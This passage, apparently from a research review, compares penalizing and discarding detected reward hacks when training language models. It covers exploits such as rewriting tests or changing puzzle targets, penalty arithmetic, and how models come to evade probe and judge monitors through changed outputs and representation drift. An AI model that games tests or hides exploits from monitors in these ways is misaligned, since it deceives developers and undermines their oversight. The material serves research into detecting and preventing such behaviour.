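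Evidence beyond the outbreak count also favors the penalty. It did better than discarding with perfect, degraded and learned detectors, and the researchers could observe a plausible mechanism for the leak under discarding in the training data. In later work by Wong and colleagues, discarding with a perfect detector failed in four of ten runs, so the leak was probably not a fluke. If the true failure rate were 40%, three runs would all escape an outbreak about 22% of the time, so the first study's mild result of 0.9% is consistent with the later one. The later runs also lasted 400 updates instead of 200, which gave a slow leak more time to grow.

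There is therefore good evidence that discarding can let some hacking through in this environment, even with a perfect detector. The evidence that a penalty is generally safer is weaker, and the study cannot provide a reliable estimate of how much safer it is.

### A gridworld where discarding worked better

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, found the opposite. Their experiment used a learner that moves around a gridworld (a small board where each move may earn a reward) instead of generating text.

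Their learner is value-based, meaning that it estimates the total reward from then on for each action in each situation and normally chooses the action with the highest estimate. It stores its experience as transitions, which each consist of a situation, an action, the reward received and the next situation. These go into a replay buffer, and the learner trains on random samples from it, so one transition can influence many updates.

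Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) adds a gate in front of this memory. The gate works by forecasting what the agent would learn from a new transition:

1. A learned reward model predicts the reward. If the prediction is close to the actual reward, the transition enters the memory without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates. One copy trains on the existing memory and the other on the memory plus the new transition.
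3. The program runs the two resulting policies from the same starting situations and scores them by what the agent currently values.
4. If the copy that used the new transition scores at least as well as the other, the transition enters the memory. If it scores worse, the program discards the transition and restarts the episode.

For a simulated run of n steps, the score is:

score = R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQₙ

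Each R is the reward the reward model predicts for one step, and Qₙ is the agent's estimate of the total reward after the last simulated step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward model and the value estimates stay frozen during scoring, so the new transition cannot change how the program scores it.

In Box Moving, a gridworld that Opryshko and colleagues designed, the agent steps on arrows to move a box up or down. The task is to move it up, but a cell at the bottom gives an unintended reward of 5. The agent first trains in a safe version without this reward. When it later receives the extra 5, the reward is much higher than the reward model predicted, so the gate compares the two copies. The copy that learns from the new transition starts going to the bottom cell and neglects the task. The frozen reward model does not count the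 extra 5, so this copy scores worse, and the gate rejects the transition.

The gate does not reject every surprising reward. It admitted all the transitions in a variant where collecting the 5 did not prevent the agent from moving the box up. A simpler rule that discarded every transition with a large prediction error also lost useful information, and the agent trained with it failed to reach the best performance.

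Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on the accuracy of the scores. If each score is within ε of the true return, the difference between two scores can be wrong by at most 2ε. The gate must therefore reject any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and it can never reject one that would raise it by more than 2ε. When the simulation follows the true rules of the environment and averages over enough runs, ε is at most:

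(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) × εR + γⁿ × εQ

Here εR is the largest error of the reward model and εQ is the largest error of the value estimates. Simulating more steps makes the score depend less on the value estimates and more on the reward model. This usually helps, because the value estimates were not trained on the forecast policy.

In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learner hacked. In Box Moving, 300 updates of safe pretraining were enough for every seed to avoid hacking, but without pretraining the method did no better than the ordinary learner.

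### Why stored punishments weakened the gate

In one experiment in Box Moving, Opryshko and colleagues replaced the reward of each transition the gate rejected with a large negative one and stored the transition in the memory. This punishment prevented hacking less effectively than discarding the rejected transitions.

The stored punishments discourage the agent from exploiting the bottom cell, as intended. But the two copies in the forecast train on the same memory, so the punishments discourage them too. The gate depends on a forecast of how the agent would behave if it learned the exploit, so it has nothing to compare when neither copy learns it.

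As an invented example, suppose the memory contains nine visits to the bottom cell, each with a punishment of −10. While exploring at random, the agent visits the cell again and receives 5. In the copy that includes this transition, the average reward for the visit is (9 × (−10) + 5) / 10 = −8.5, so that copy still avoids the cell, behaves like the other copy and gets the same score. Because the gate accepts ties, the new transition enters the memory with its full reward of 5.

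More such visits can enter in the same way. After 19 of them, their total reward of 95 outweighs the total punishment of −90, and the agent may begin to favour the cell. If both copies already favour it, comparing them will not reveal the exploit. A real learner estimates values for many connected situations, so the number of visits needed would differ, but stored punishments could still hide the danger until the exploit was well established.

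Discarding avoids this because it keeps no record of rejected transitions in the memory, so the next visit to the cell again produces two copies that behave differently.

### Why the result may not carry over to GRPO

In the run_tests() experiments, GRPO generated fresh rollouts for every update and did not store or reuse earlier ones. A penalty therefore directly influenced only one update and affected later training only through the weights.

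The detectors were also more independent of the learner. An outcome check that runs the original tests gives the same result whether or not earlier penalties discouraged the exploit. MCVL's gate uses copies of the learner to detect exploits, so changing what the learner has learned can directly impair detection. A probe that reads a model's activations during training is somewhat more like MCVL, because training can change those activations.

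The two experiments also discard different things. In the coding study, the perfect detector flagged an answer only if it met a definition of hacking, whereas MCVL rejects a transition if learning from it would lead to worse behaviour. A correct solution with a fake run_tests() is not itself an exploit, but a forecast could in principle show that training on it makes future exploits more likely. Discarding based on such forecasts might therefore avoid the leak that weakened discarding under GRPO.

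None of these studies tried such a gate on a language model, and it would take a lot of compute. On the robot tasks, MCVL made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower, even though it checked only surprising rewards. For a language model, each check would require training two copies for several updates and then generating more rollouts to score them. The gate would also need a reward model that had learned the intended task from data without exploits. If the reward model already gave the exploit high scores, the gate would not block it.

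Opryshko and colleagues used a large negative reward, whereas the coding study's penalty only cancelled the gain from a true exploit. They also compared punishment with discarding in only one small gridworld. Their finding is good evidence that punishment can interfere with a detector that depends on the learner's own memory, but weak evidence about GRPO with an outcome check.

Although the two studies had opposite results, the less effective response in each left misleading examples in the training data. Under GRPO, discarding left in examples where fake test functions accompanied correct answers. In MCVL, punishment left negative rewards that hid what the agent would otherwise have learned.

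### Other comparisons of the two responses

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, also compared penalizing with discarding, using the same detector for both. They trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, in six toy environments. Each detector caught some forms of an exploit and never caught others. Both methods nearly eliminated the forms the detector could catch but left high rates of hacking in the forms it missed.

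Discarding let detectable forms of hacking through with run_tests() but apparently not here, possibly because the detectors differed. In one of the toy environments, the exploit was to add certain words to an answer, and the detector flagged those words whether or not the answer was correct, so discarding also removed correct answers that contained them. The researchers deliberately chose environments in which penalties would leave undetected hacking, so their results cannot show which response is better in general.

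In a second experiment, Ward and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples. They trained Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents doing coding tasks, and half of the records contained reward hacks. To simulate a detector with low recall, they labelled only a fifth of the hacks. Discarding the labelled examples still left a training set that was about 44% hacks.

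As the equivalent of a penalty, the researchers reversed the update on examples labelled as hacks, making them less likely. On 99 new tasks, the model trained this way hacked less than about 5% of the time, and the model trained with discarding hacked more often. This fits the idea that negative examples can teach a model to avoid hacks that nobody labelled, whereas discarding does not teach this. But the researchers tried several strengths for the reversed updates and reported the best, and they trained each model only once. The data was also fixed, so the model could not respond by exploring new exploits.

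Khalifa and colleagues compared penalizing exploits during reinforcement learning with removing them beforehand from the supervised fine-tuning examples. Both methods kept hacking below 20% and preserved the model's ability to do the task. With the cleaned examples, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. This approach prevents the model from acquiring a tendency to hack, so its success is weak evidence about discarding exploits that the model discovers later.

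The two other environments that Wong and colleagues built provide more direct evidence. With a probe as the detector, discarding reduced hacking more than a penalty did in medical chat, but slightly less when the model had to write biographies. So the advantage penalties had in the first coding study does not always hold, even for the same model and training algorithm.

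## How large does the penalty have to be?

Exploits that the detector misses still earn full reward, so a penalty that only cancels the gain from a caught exploit is too small unless the detector catches every exploit.

### The break-even rule

Let H be the reward for an exploit, F the reward for an honest failure, P the penalty and r the detector's recall. A share r of exploits end with H − P and the rest keep H, so exploits earn H − rP on average. This is less than a failure earns if

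P > (H − F) / r

In the run_tests() environment, H is 3.5 and F is 0.5. With a perfect detector, any penalty above 3.0 is enough. The minimum rises to 3.33 at 90% recall and to 5.88 at 51%, the recall of the probe described earlier.

One of the thirty runs in the first coding study failed because its penalty was slightly too small. The detector caught 90% of exploits and the penalty was 3.0, so the expected reward for an exploit was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. After about 50 updates, a few exploits escaped detection and raised the average reward for exploits above that of all rollouts, so training reinforced them. By update 100, exploits made up about a fifth of each batch and their average reward had settled at 0.8. Hacking kept spreading because wrong answers earned only 0.5. With a penalty of 4.0, exploits would have earned less than wrong answers, averaging 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 3.5 =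 −0.10.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes this calculation when exploits are rare. Suppose a group contains 15 honest failures and one exploit. With a penalty of 3.0, a caught exploit earns 0.5, the same as the honest failures, so the group has no effect on the update. A missed exploit gets an advantage of √15, or about +3.87, so the only updates from these groups reinforce hacking.

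With any penalty above 3.0, a caught exploit in such a group gets −3.87. At 90% recall, the updates discourage the exploit nine times for every time they encourage it. If recall is below 50%, the updates encourage a rare exploit more often than they discourage it, however large the penalty. Once exploits are common, most groups contain both caught and missed ones, and the break-even rule becomes a better guide.

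### Why hacking starts on hard problems

False positives lower the average reward for honest attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability s, the detector's false-positive rate is f and the penalty is P, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − fP on average. With a 10% false-positive rate and a penalty of 3.0, the average is 0.2 + 3s. An exploit earns 0.8, so it earns a higher reward than an honest attempt if s is below 0.2.

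Wong and colleagues make this comparison for a simulated detector that is 90% accurate. The model solves about 35% of problems when hacking usually starts, so an honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average, well above the exploit's 0.8. But GRPO compares rollouts only with others on the same problem. On a problem the model solves 5% of the time, an honest attempt earns only 0.35 on average, so the update favours the exploit. The model can then carry the habit over from the hardest problems to ones it could have solved.

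The break-even rule with false positives and a chance of success is

P > (1 − s)(H − F) / (r − f)

For a problem the model never solves, a 10% false-positive rate raises the minimum penalty from 3.33 to 3.75. If the detector flags honest rollouts as often as exploits, no penalty works.

Wong and colleagues also varied problem difficulty directly. They trained on three sets of 992 problems, of which the model could initially solve 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a detector, every run on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 updates later on the easiest set. Runs with a judge or probe penalty showed the same trend. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 updates made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

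Without a penalty, an exploit always earns at least as much reward as an honest attempt, so the rule alone can't explain why some of the easy runs escaped reward hacking. But the exploit gains less on easier problems. Its average gain over an honest attempt is 3(1 − s), where s is the solve rate, so it falls from 2.4 at a solve rate of 20% to about 1.5 at 49%. The gain shrinks further if the model gets better at the problems before it discovers the loophole.

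### When a penalty is too large

A larger penalty also does more damage when the detector flags a correct solution by mistake. With a penalty of 4.0, that solution earns −0.5, which is less than a wrong answer earns.

If false positives are common enough, the model may do best by not trying to solve the task. The earlier examples of collapse into trivial programs show how this can happen. A trivial program that compiles and is never flagged always earns 0.5. An honest attempt earns more on average only if fP is less than 3s, so the penalty must stay below 3s/f.

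The table applies both limits to the detectors discussed so far, assuming their recall and false-positive rates stay constant. The last two columns are for a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, about its average before training.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Minimum penalty, never solved | Minimum penalty, 20% solved | Maximum penalty, 20% solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
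| 90% accurate, random errors | 90% | 10% | 3.75 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 4.7 | 3.8 | 17 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 7.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

A wide range of penalties falls between the limits with the judge, but with the probe, a penalty large enough for the unsolvable problems is too large for those the model sometimes solves.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several penalty sizes. The model could not edit the tests, but they told it that recognizing the example inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success. Some training problems also had deliberately wrong tests that no honest solution could pass. A pass earned a reward of 1, and the penalty was the detector's score times a weight.

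They compared two detectors. One read the model's activations from when it wrote its answer. The other, a self-report probe, added a question about whether the model had responded truthfully, followed by the fixed answer "Yes", and read the activations at that point. The table shows what share of the passing answers on held-out problems were cheats.

| Penalty weight | Activation detector | Self-report probe |
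|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | 30% | 39% |
| 10 | 3% | 4% |

With graded scores, the average score for exploits replaces recall, and the average score for honest rollouts replaces the false-positive rate. At a penalty weight of 1, the activation detector gave exploits an average score of 0.89 and failures 0.05, which left exploits with an average reward of 0.11 and failures with −0.05. On problems with no honest solution, cheating therefore still got a higher reward than failing. By the same calculation, to make the reward for cheating lower, the weight would have to exceed about 1.2 for this detector and 1.9 for the self-report probe.

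The arithmetic may also explain why a weight of 1 worked much better than 0.5 with the activation detector. At 1, exploiting earned more reward on average than honest work only if the model solved the problem less than about 15% of the time. At 0.5, the threshold was about 60%. But at 0.5 the self-report probe left less cheating than the activation detector, even though it penalized exploits more lightly, and Jiang and colleagues could not explain why.

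In further runs with a penalty weight of 2, using only problems with correct tests, the activation detector left cheating at 2% to 4%. Results for the self-report probe were less stable, at 3% over four seeds and 16% over eight. The estimated minimum weight for that probe is 1.9, so a weight of 2 leaves little margin.

At a weight of 10, longer training led to the opposite problem. After 360 updates with the self-report probe, the models had stopped cheating, but 90% of their answers contained no code. Only 2% of attempts were honest passes, compared with 22% with the activation detector. Within the first 120 updates, the probe was already deducting about 2 points from the average honest pass, twice what a pass earned. Jiang and colleagues say the answers without code are consistent with this imbalance. A self-report probe trained on more complete labels did not cause the same decline at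 this weight, so the weight was not harmful in itself.

### Countdown-Code: a small penalty that still worked

A penalty that leaves hacking better rewarded than failure can still suppress hacking if the model can solve most of the problems. Khalifa and colleagues' Countdown-Code experiments are the clearest example.

In one number puzzle, the model must make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each number once. It can cheat by rewriting the test to always return "True", or by changing the target to 175, which equals 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

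Khalifa and colleagues tried eight models, and only two learned to cheat when reinforcement learning started from the released version. Several others learned to cheat only if they had first been trained on examples of cheating. These examples came from a set of 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which the models were trained to imitate. All the solutions had passed the test, but o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still cheated very rarely after this supervised stage, but after reinforcement learning it cheated on 96% of the puzzles in the final evaluation.

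They then repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty p of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so an exploit still earned a reward of 1 − p. A file comparison can catch every exploit in this environment, so the break-even penalty is 1, which is higher than all three penalties.

All three nevertheless brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The share of puzzles the model really solved kept rising. Telling the model not to modify the tests also reduced hacking, but under the stricter version of this instruction the share of solved puzzles fell to zero.

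The penalties also reduced cheating on other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the judge model classified 38% of the unpenalized model's passing solutions as cheats. This share fell to 15% as the penalty increased. On LeetCode problems, it fell from 14% to 3%.

This is probably because exploits competed with correct solutions as well as failures. An honest attempt earns s on average, so it earns more than an exploit if s is greater than 1 − p. That requires the model to solve a puzzle more than a quarter of the time with the largest penalty, and more than three quarters of the time with the smallest.

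GRPO's normalization makes even the smallest penalty more effective than that. Suppose a group contains one correct solution and seven exploits. Without a penalty, they all earn 1, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. With a penalty of 0.25, the correct solution gets an advantage of +2.65 and each exploit gets −0.38. A penalty of 0.75 gives the same advantages, because the group has only two reward levels. Once the model sometimes solves a puzzle, a small penalty can therefore push it strongly towards solving that puzzle more often.

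When a group contains only exploits and failures, training still favours the exploits at all three penalties. If this explanation is correct, the remaining hacking should be concentrated on puzzles the model cannot solve. The explanation would also fit Wong and colleagues' finding that a penalty of half the task reward did not reduce hacking in the harder run_tests() environment.

The model learned to solve more of the puzzles, about 78%, without any penalty than under any other treatment. This was the run described earlier, in which Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples, fewer than 200, before the supervised stage. This filter requires a reliable check of the true answers, but only once, on a fixed set of examples.

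Filtering the examples can't stop a model from discovering the exploit by itself, as two of the eight did. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, always cheated by changing the target, while the 7B model trained on o4-mini's solutions almost always rewrote the test. The supervised examples seem to have taught the 7B model a particular way to cheat as well as a tendency to cheat.

### Hacking that declines and then returns

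The break-even calculation treats H as fixed, but a model can also become better at exploiting. Wu and Tang saw this in both Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with five seeds for each model. The rewards were the same as in the run_tests() environment, and hacking developed in three phases:

1. In the first 10 or so updates, the models often rewrote the tests but included real checks that their own solutions failed. These attempts earned little.
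2. From about update 10 to 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, but they rarely succeeded.
3. After about update 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. This soon dominated training.

Without a penalty, an attempted exploit that succeeds with probability q earns 0.5 + 3q on average, while an honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns 0.5 + 3s. In the first phase, q was presumably lower than s, so exploiting earned less than honest work even without a penalty. By the third phase, q was close to 1 and s was still low. A developer who sees test tampering decline after 20 updates therefore can't assume that the penalty has worked.

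Earning more reward from honest work can prevent the rebound. When Wu and Tang switched from medium and hard problems to easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and did not return to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did. This agrees with their experiments, described earlier, in which limiting the number of correct rollouts in each update made hacking start sooner.

### A penalty based on a shortcut signal

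Wu and Tang propose a penalty that needs no labelled exploits. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations. One pair, for example, contrasts closing support tickets without fixing anything with fixing the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in the model's activations over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, which they use to score rollouts, and checked it on the other 20.

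They call the method Advantage Modification. The version discussed earlier subtracts 2.0 for every standard deviation above the group's average score. The other version multiplies the reward of an above-average rollout by

1 − α / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the average, and α, normally 2.0, sets the strength. The table compares the two versions against a penalty from a judge model. Hacking rates come from tests with the loophole open, and the share of LeetCode problems solved comes from tests with it closed.

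| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Shortcut penalty, subtracted | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Shortcut penalty, multiplied | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

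Both versions use a strength of 2.0, but the resulting penalties differ greatly in size. For an exploit one standard deviation above the average, subtraction lowers the reward from 3.5 to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for a failure. Multiplication lowers it to about −1.6. With α at 1.0, multiplication would leave about 0.94, again more than a failure earns, and Phi-4-mini's hacking rate at that setting was 84%. Whether the penalty exceeds the break-even point may therefore explain much of the difference.

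At a strength of 2.0, the multiplier is never positive for an above-average rollout, so even a correct solution in a group without exploits loses all of its reward or more if its score is slightly above average. The penalty still did little harm in practice. In an environment without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of the problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it. The penalty probably fell on correct and incorrect answers alike, so much of its effect averaged out.

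### Penalties written during training

Creative writing and counselling often have no test to run and no list of known exploits. Developers may instead use a preference reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The gain from an exploit then depends on the reward model's quirks, so nobody can calculate the break-even penalty beforehand.

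Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduce a system called Dynalize that adds penalties as new exploits appear:

1. Every five updates, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their rewards and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage.
2. It describes a habit as a written rule, supported by examples from at least two different prompts. Another check rejects rules that overlap with existing ones, and each round adds at most one.
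3. A smaller judge model checks every new rollout against all active rules and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each match.
4. The system retires a rule when none of the sampled rollouts match it any longer.

Baldo and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 updates on each of two tasks, counselling and creative writing. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Nearly all the stories eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The rules target habits like these, which are harmless in a single reply but become a problem through repetition.

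Without penalties, the reward kept rising in both tasks while quality on a separate benchmark fell. The counselling score, on a scale from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. With Dynalize, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In creative writing, the final score out of 100 was 54.8 without penalties and 60.5 with them. The same model wrote the rules and judged the benchmarks, but the advantage in counselling also held with two other judge models.

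With a fixed deduction of 0.5, some of the most common habits, such as asking several questions at once, persisted at low rates until the end of training. Rarer habits disappeared within a few updates. If a habit raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5, it still increases the total reward after one deduction, although a reply that breaks several rules loses 0.5 for each.

Dynalize also cannot penalize a habit until it appears in the sample. Each sample contains two rollouts for each of 16 prompts. If a habit occurs independently in 1% of rollouts, the chance of seeing it on at least two prompts is about 4%. At 10%, the chance is about 84%. A rare but serious exploit could therefore go unpenalized for a long time.

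Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of replies to its roughly 30,000 training examples. Each pair had one reply that broke a rule and a good one that did not. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on a standard test. When they trained a policy on it without penalties, the reward again rose while the counselling score eventually fell. The habits that Dynalize found this time were mostly different from the earlier ones.

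## Does training on a detector's verdict teach the model to evade it?

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when a model is penalized for exploits a judge finds in its written reasoning, it can keep using the exploits and learn to hide them. According to Wong and colleagues, later work suggested that judges that read only the final output can cause the same problem, and that models change their activations to evade a probe when its score makes up most of the reward.

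Wong and colleagues studied which choices make such evasion more or less likely. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments, with ten seeds per setting. Runs lasted 400 updates in the coding and medical chat environments and 200 in the biography environment. The model answered without writing any reasoning, so the judge could read only the answer, and the probe could read only the activations for that answer.

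Neither detector offered much protection in its basic form. With the standard penalty of 3.0, most coding runs still ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, while models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer than a model trained without the loophole.

### Two ways to get past a probe

Wong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evasion. In semantic evasion, the model writes exploits that the probe would have missed even before training. In representation evasion, the model's internal activations change, so the probe gives the same text a lower score than before.

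To tell them apart, the researchers run the trained model's answers through the original model and apply the probe to the original model's activations. A low score means the text itself evades the probe. They then subtract this score from the probe's score on the trained model's activations. The difference, which they call representation drift, is negative if training has changed the activations in a way that lowers the score.

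Suppose an early exploit scores 0.90 and the threshold for a flag is 0.48. Later in training, the model writes a different exploit, which scores 0.60 on the original model's activations and 0.36 on the current model's. The drop from 0.90 to 0.60 comes from the change in the text. The further drop of 0.24 comes from representation drift and takes the score below the threshold.

In all the runs with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion appeared only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. This order makes sense because the probe missed about half of all exploits from the start, so the model could gain reward by hacking without any change in its activations. Once exploits filled the batch, those just below the probe's threshold received 3.0 more reward than nearly identical ones just above it, which probably pushed training steadily toward lower probe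 scores. A developer who examined only the final model would find both kinds of evasion and could easily blame the change in activations for hacking that had started without it.

Earlier work had found this kind of drift when the training algorithm could optimize directly against the probe. Here the drift occurred even though the algorithm received only a reward for each rollout and had no access to the probe's inner workings.

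The researchers also had probes for four other layers, trained on the same data but not used for the penalty. Drift was strong at layer 22, the layer used for the penalty, and weaker at layer 18. Layer 9 showed no drift, and layers 27 and 35 moved slightly in the opposite direction.

This looks like evasion of the probe, but a long run of hacking may instead have changed how the model represents test overwriting in general. The researchers had chosen layer 22 because the probe worked best there, and a general change might also be largest at that layer. The probe becomes less useful in either case.

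### A probe can fail in a run with no hacking

In one coding run, Wong and colleagues set the probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of rollouts at the start. The model never hacked in this run, so every flag was a false positive. Over 400 updates, the flags fell almost to zero while representation drift grew to about −0.2. When the researchers then tested the probe on stored exploits from other runs, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%.

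By the usual measures, this run was a success. The model did not hack, and the probe seemed to become more accurate because it raised fewer false alarms. But if the model had discovered a loophole later, the probe would have missed about half of the exploits. A developer can discover this only by regularly testing the detector on a fixed set of known exploits.

Drift can arise even when every rollout is honest. Suppose all eight rollouts on a hard problem are honest failures and the probe wrongly flags two of them. With a penalty of 3.0, the flagged failures earn −2.5 and the others 0.5, so the advantages are −1.73 and +0.58. Because the answers are equally wrong, the update from this group can only train the model to get a lower probe score.

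If the developer discards the two flagged failures instead, the other six have equal rewards and the group has no effect. This is probably why discarding completely prevented representation drift in the probe runs. Discarding did not prevent all hacking, because exploits that the probe already missed stayed in the update with their full reward.

### How exploits changed under a judge

A judge reads only text, so the model can evade it only by writing differently. To find out what changed, Wong and colleagues had a language model propose traits that distinguished some rollouts from others. They scored rollouts from around the time hacking began to rise sharply and tested 70 traits and text measures. The table shows how common some of these were among exploits, and whether the judge classified exploits with each one more or less accurately.

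| Trait | No detector | Judge penalty | Judge's accuracy on exploits with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5% | 29% | Slightly lower |
| Labelled printouts of test cases | 5% | 21% | Slightly lower |
| Comment admitting that the code is broken or unfinished | 42% | 6% | Higher |
| Text before the code | 20% | 37% | Higher |
| No text before the code | 90% | 64% | Lower |

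The first three rows are consistent with evasion, because exploits came to look more like careful work and far fewer of them admitted their faults. The changes in the last two rows should have made the judge's task easier, which does not fit evasion. All the correlations were weak, at most 0.17 in size, so no single trait explains much of the judge's failure.

Over the first three seeds, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 points. The researchers then gave the same rollouts to three judges not used in training. Accuracy fell by 34 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33 for Kimi K2.5 and 30 for GLM 5.1. A developer therefore can't rely on a second judge as an independent check, at least if it resembles the first. The researchers caution that stronger or better-instructed judges might have stayed accurate. The estimates are also rough because they come from only three seeds. For GLM 5.1, the 95% confidence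 interval runs from 12 to 48 points.

Tests before training did not predict which judge would work best. On stored coding answers, GLM 5.1 had a recall of 67.0% and a false-positive rate of 4.2%, almost the same as the 67.3% and 3.5% of the main judge, Qwen3 235B. But models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

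### Why random errors do less harm

To separate the effects of the number of errors and their pattern, Wong and colleagues again used simulated detectors with random errors. The detectors that were 70% or 90% accurate suppressed hacking at least as well as real probes and judges of equal or higher accuracy.

The simulated detector with 70% accuracy flags 70% of exploits, about as many as the judge, but it also flags 30% of innocent rollouts, compared with the judge's 3.5%. By the break-even rule, on a problem the model never solves, the penalty would have to exceed 7.5 with the simulated detector and 4.7 with the judge. The judge should therefore have been clearly better than the simulated detector, and would have been if its error rates had stayed the same during training.

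If a detector's errors are random, training doesn't change its error rate, because every version of an exploit is equally likely to escape. But real detectors miss some versions more often than others, and training can shift the model towards those versions. Suppose a detector catches 95% of exploits in one style and 45% of those in another. If nine in ten exploits are in the first style, its recall is 90%. With a penalty of 3.0, exploits in the first style earn 0.65 on average and those in the second earn 2.15, so the second style spreads. As it takes over, recall falls towards 45%, even though the detector has not changed.

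*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. It grouped worthless answers into families, such as gibberish or phrases that only introduce some reasoning. A judge's acceptance rate for a single answer differed from the average for its family by up to 67 percentage points. A low average error rate can therefore hide an answer that the judge nearly always accepts, and GRPO can reinforce that answer if the model produces it.

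The same study tries to predict such failures before training from how often the starting model produces a worthless answer and how often the judge accepts it. Estimating the first rate takes 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of the number generated in one training run. A developer could use this kind of test to choose between judges that look equally accurate on average.

### How much influence should the detector have?

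Wong and colleagues measure a detector's influence by its "monitor reward dominance". This is the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 updates:

dominance = average of |penalty| / (|reward for compiling| + |reward for correctness|)

The model produces almost no exploits that early in training, so the measure mostly reflects penalties on innocent rollouts. In the coding environment, the model earns a reward of about 1.1 per rollout at the start. If the probe flags 9.6% of innocent rollouts and the penalty is 3.0, the average penalty is 0.29, which gives a dominance of about 0.26.

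The researchers varied the weight of the penalty, the threshold for a flag, and the form of the response, which could be a graded penalty, a fixed penalty above the threshold, or discarding. The next table shows the effect of the threshold. Its last two columns are estimates for a penalty of 3.0, and the final one shows how much more reward an exploit earns on average than an honest failure.

| Threshold (intended false-positive rate) | Recall on coding exploits | Actual false-positive rate | Dominance | Exploit's gain |
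|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.02 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 51% | 9.6% | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 88% | 40% | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Greater dominance correlated with less hacking (−0.65). Penalties did not reduce hacking when they had half the standard weight or low recall. In those runs, the model learned to hack despite the light or infrequent penalties, without having to evade the detector first.

Greater dominance also correlated with more representation drift in the probe runs, but much more weakly (−0.24). The researchers could not study the relationship properly for judges because judge dominance never exceeded 0.15.

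The strongest setting was a graded probe penalty at twice the standard weight, which could take up to 6.0 off a rollout's reward. In 40% of these runs, the model collapsed into writing worthless programs of the kind described earlier. From the start of training, the average penalty was close to the reward for a correct solution, which left little incentive to solve problems. A graded penalty also makes the update favour lower probe scores among equally wrong answers. Average drift was −0.62 in collapsed probe runs, compared with −0.24 in ordinary runs with the basic probe.

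A developer who penalizes detected hacks therefore has to accept some risk of evasion in return for less hacking. Discarding the hacks can avoid this tradeoff when the detector is a probe, as the absence of drift shows, but it brought no benefit when the detector was a judge.

### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues used their findings to choose a set of changes, which they tested in the two other environments. They lowered the detector's threshold to catch more exploits, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and switched to a more capable judge. When the detector was a probe, they also discarded flagged rollouts instead of penalizing them.

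Easier problems had already reduced hacking in the coding environment. They also limited the damage when hacking did occur, since models trained on the easiest problems solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems than models trained on the hardest. Giving partial credit for each test passed, another way to reward honest work, had no clear effect.

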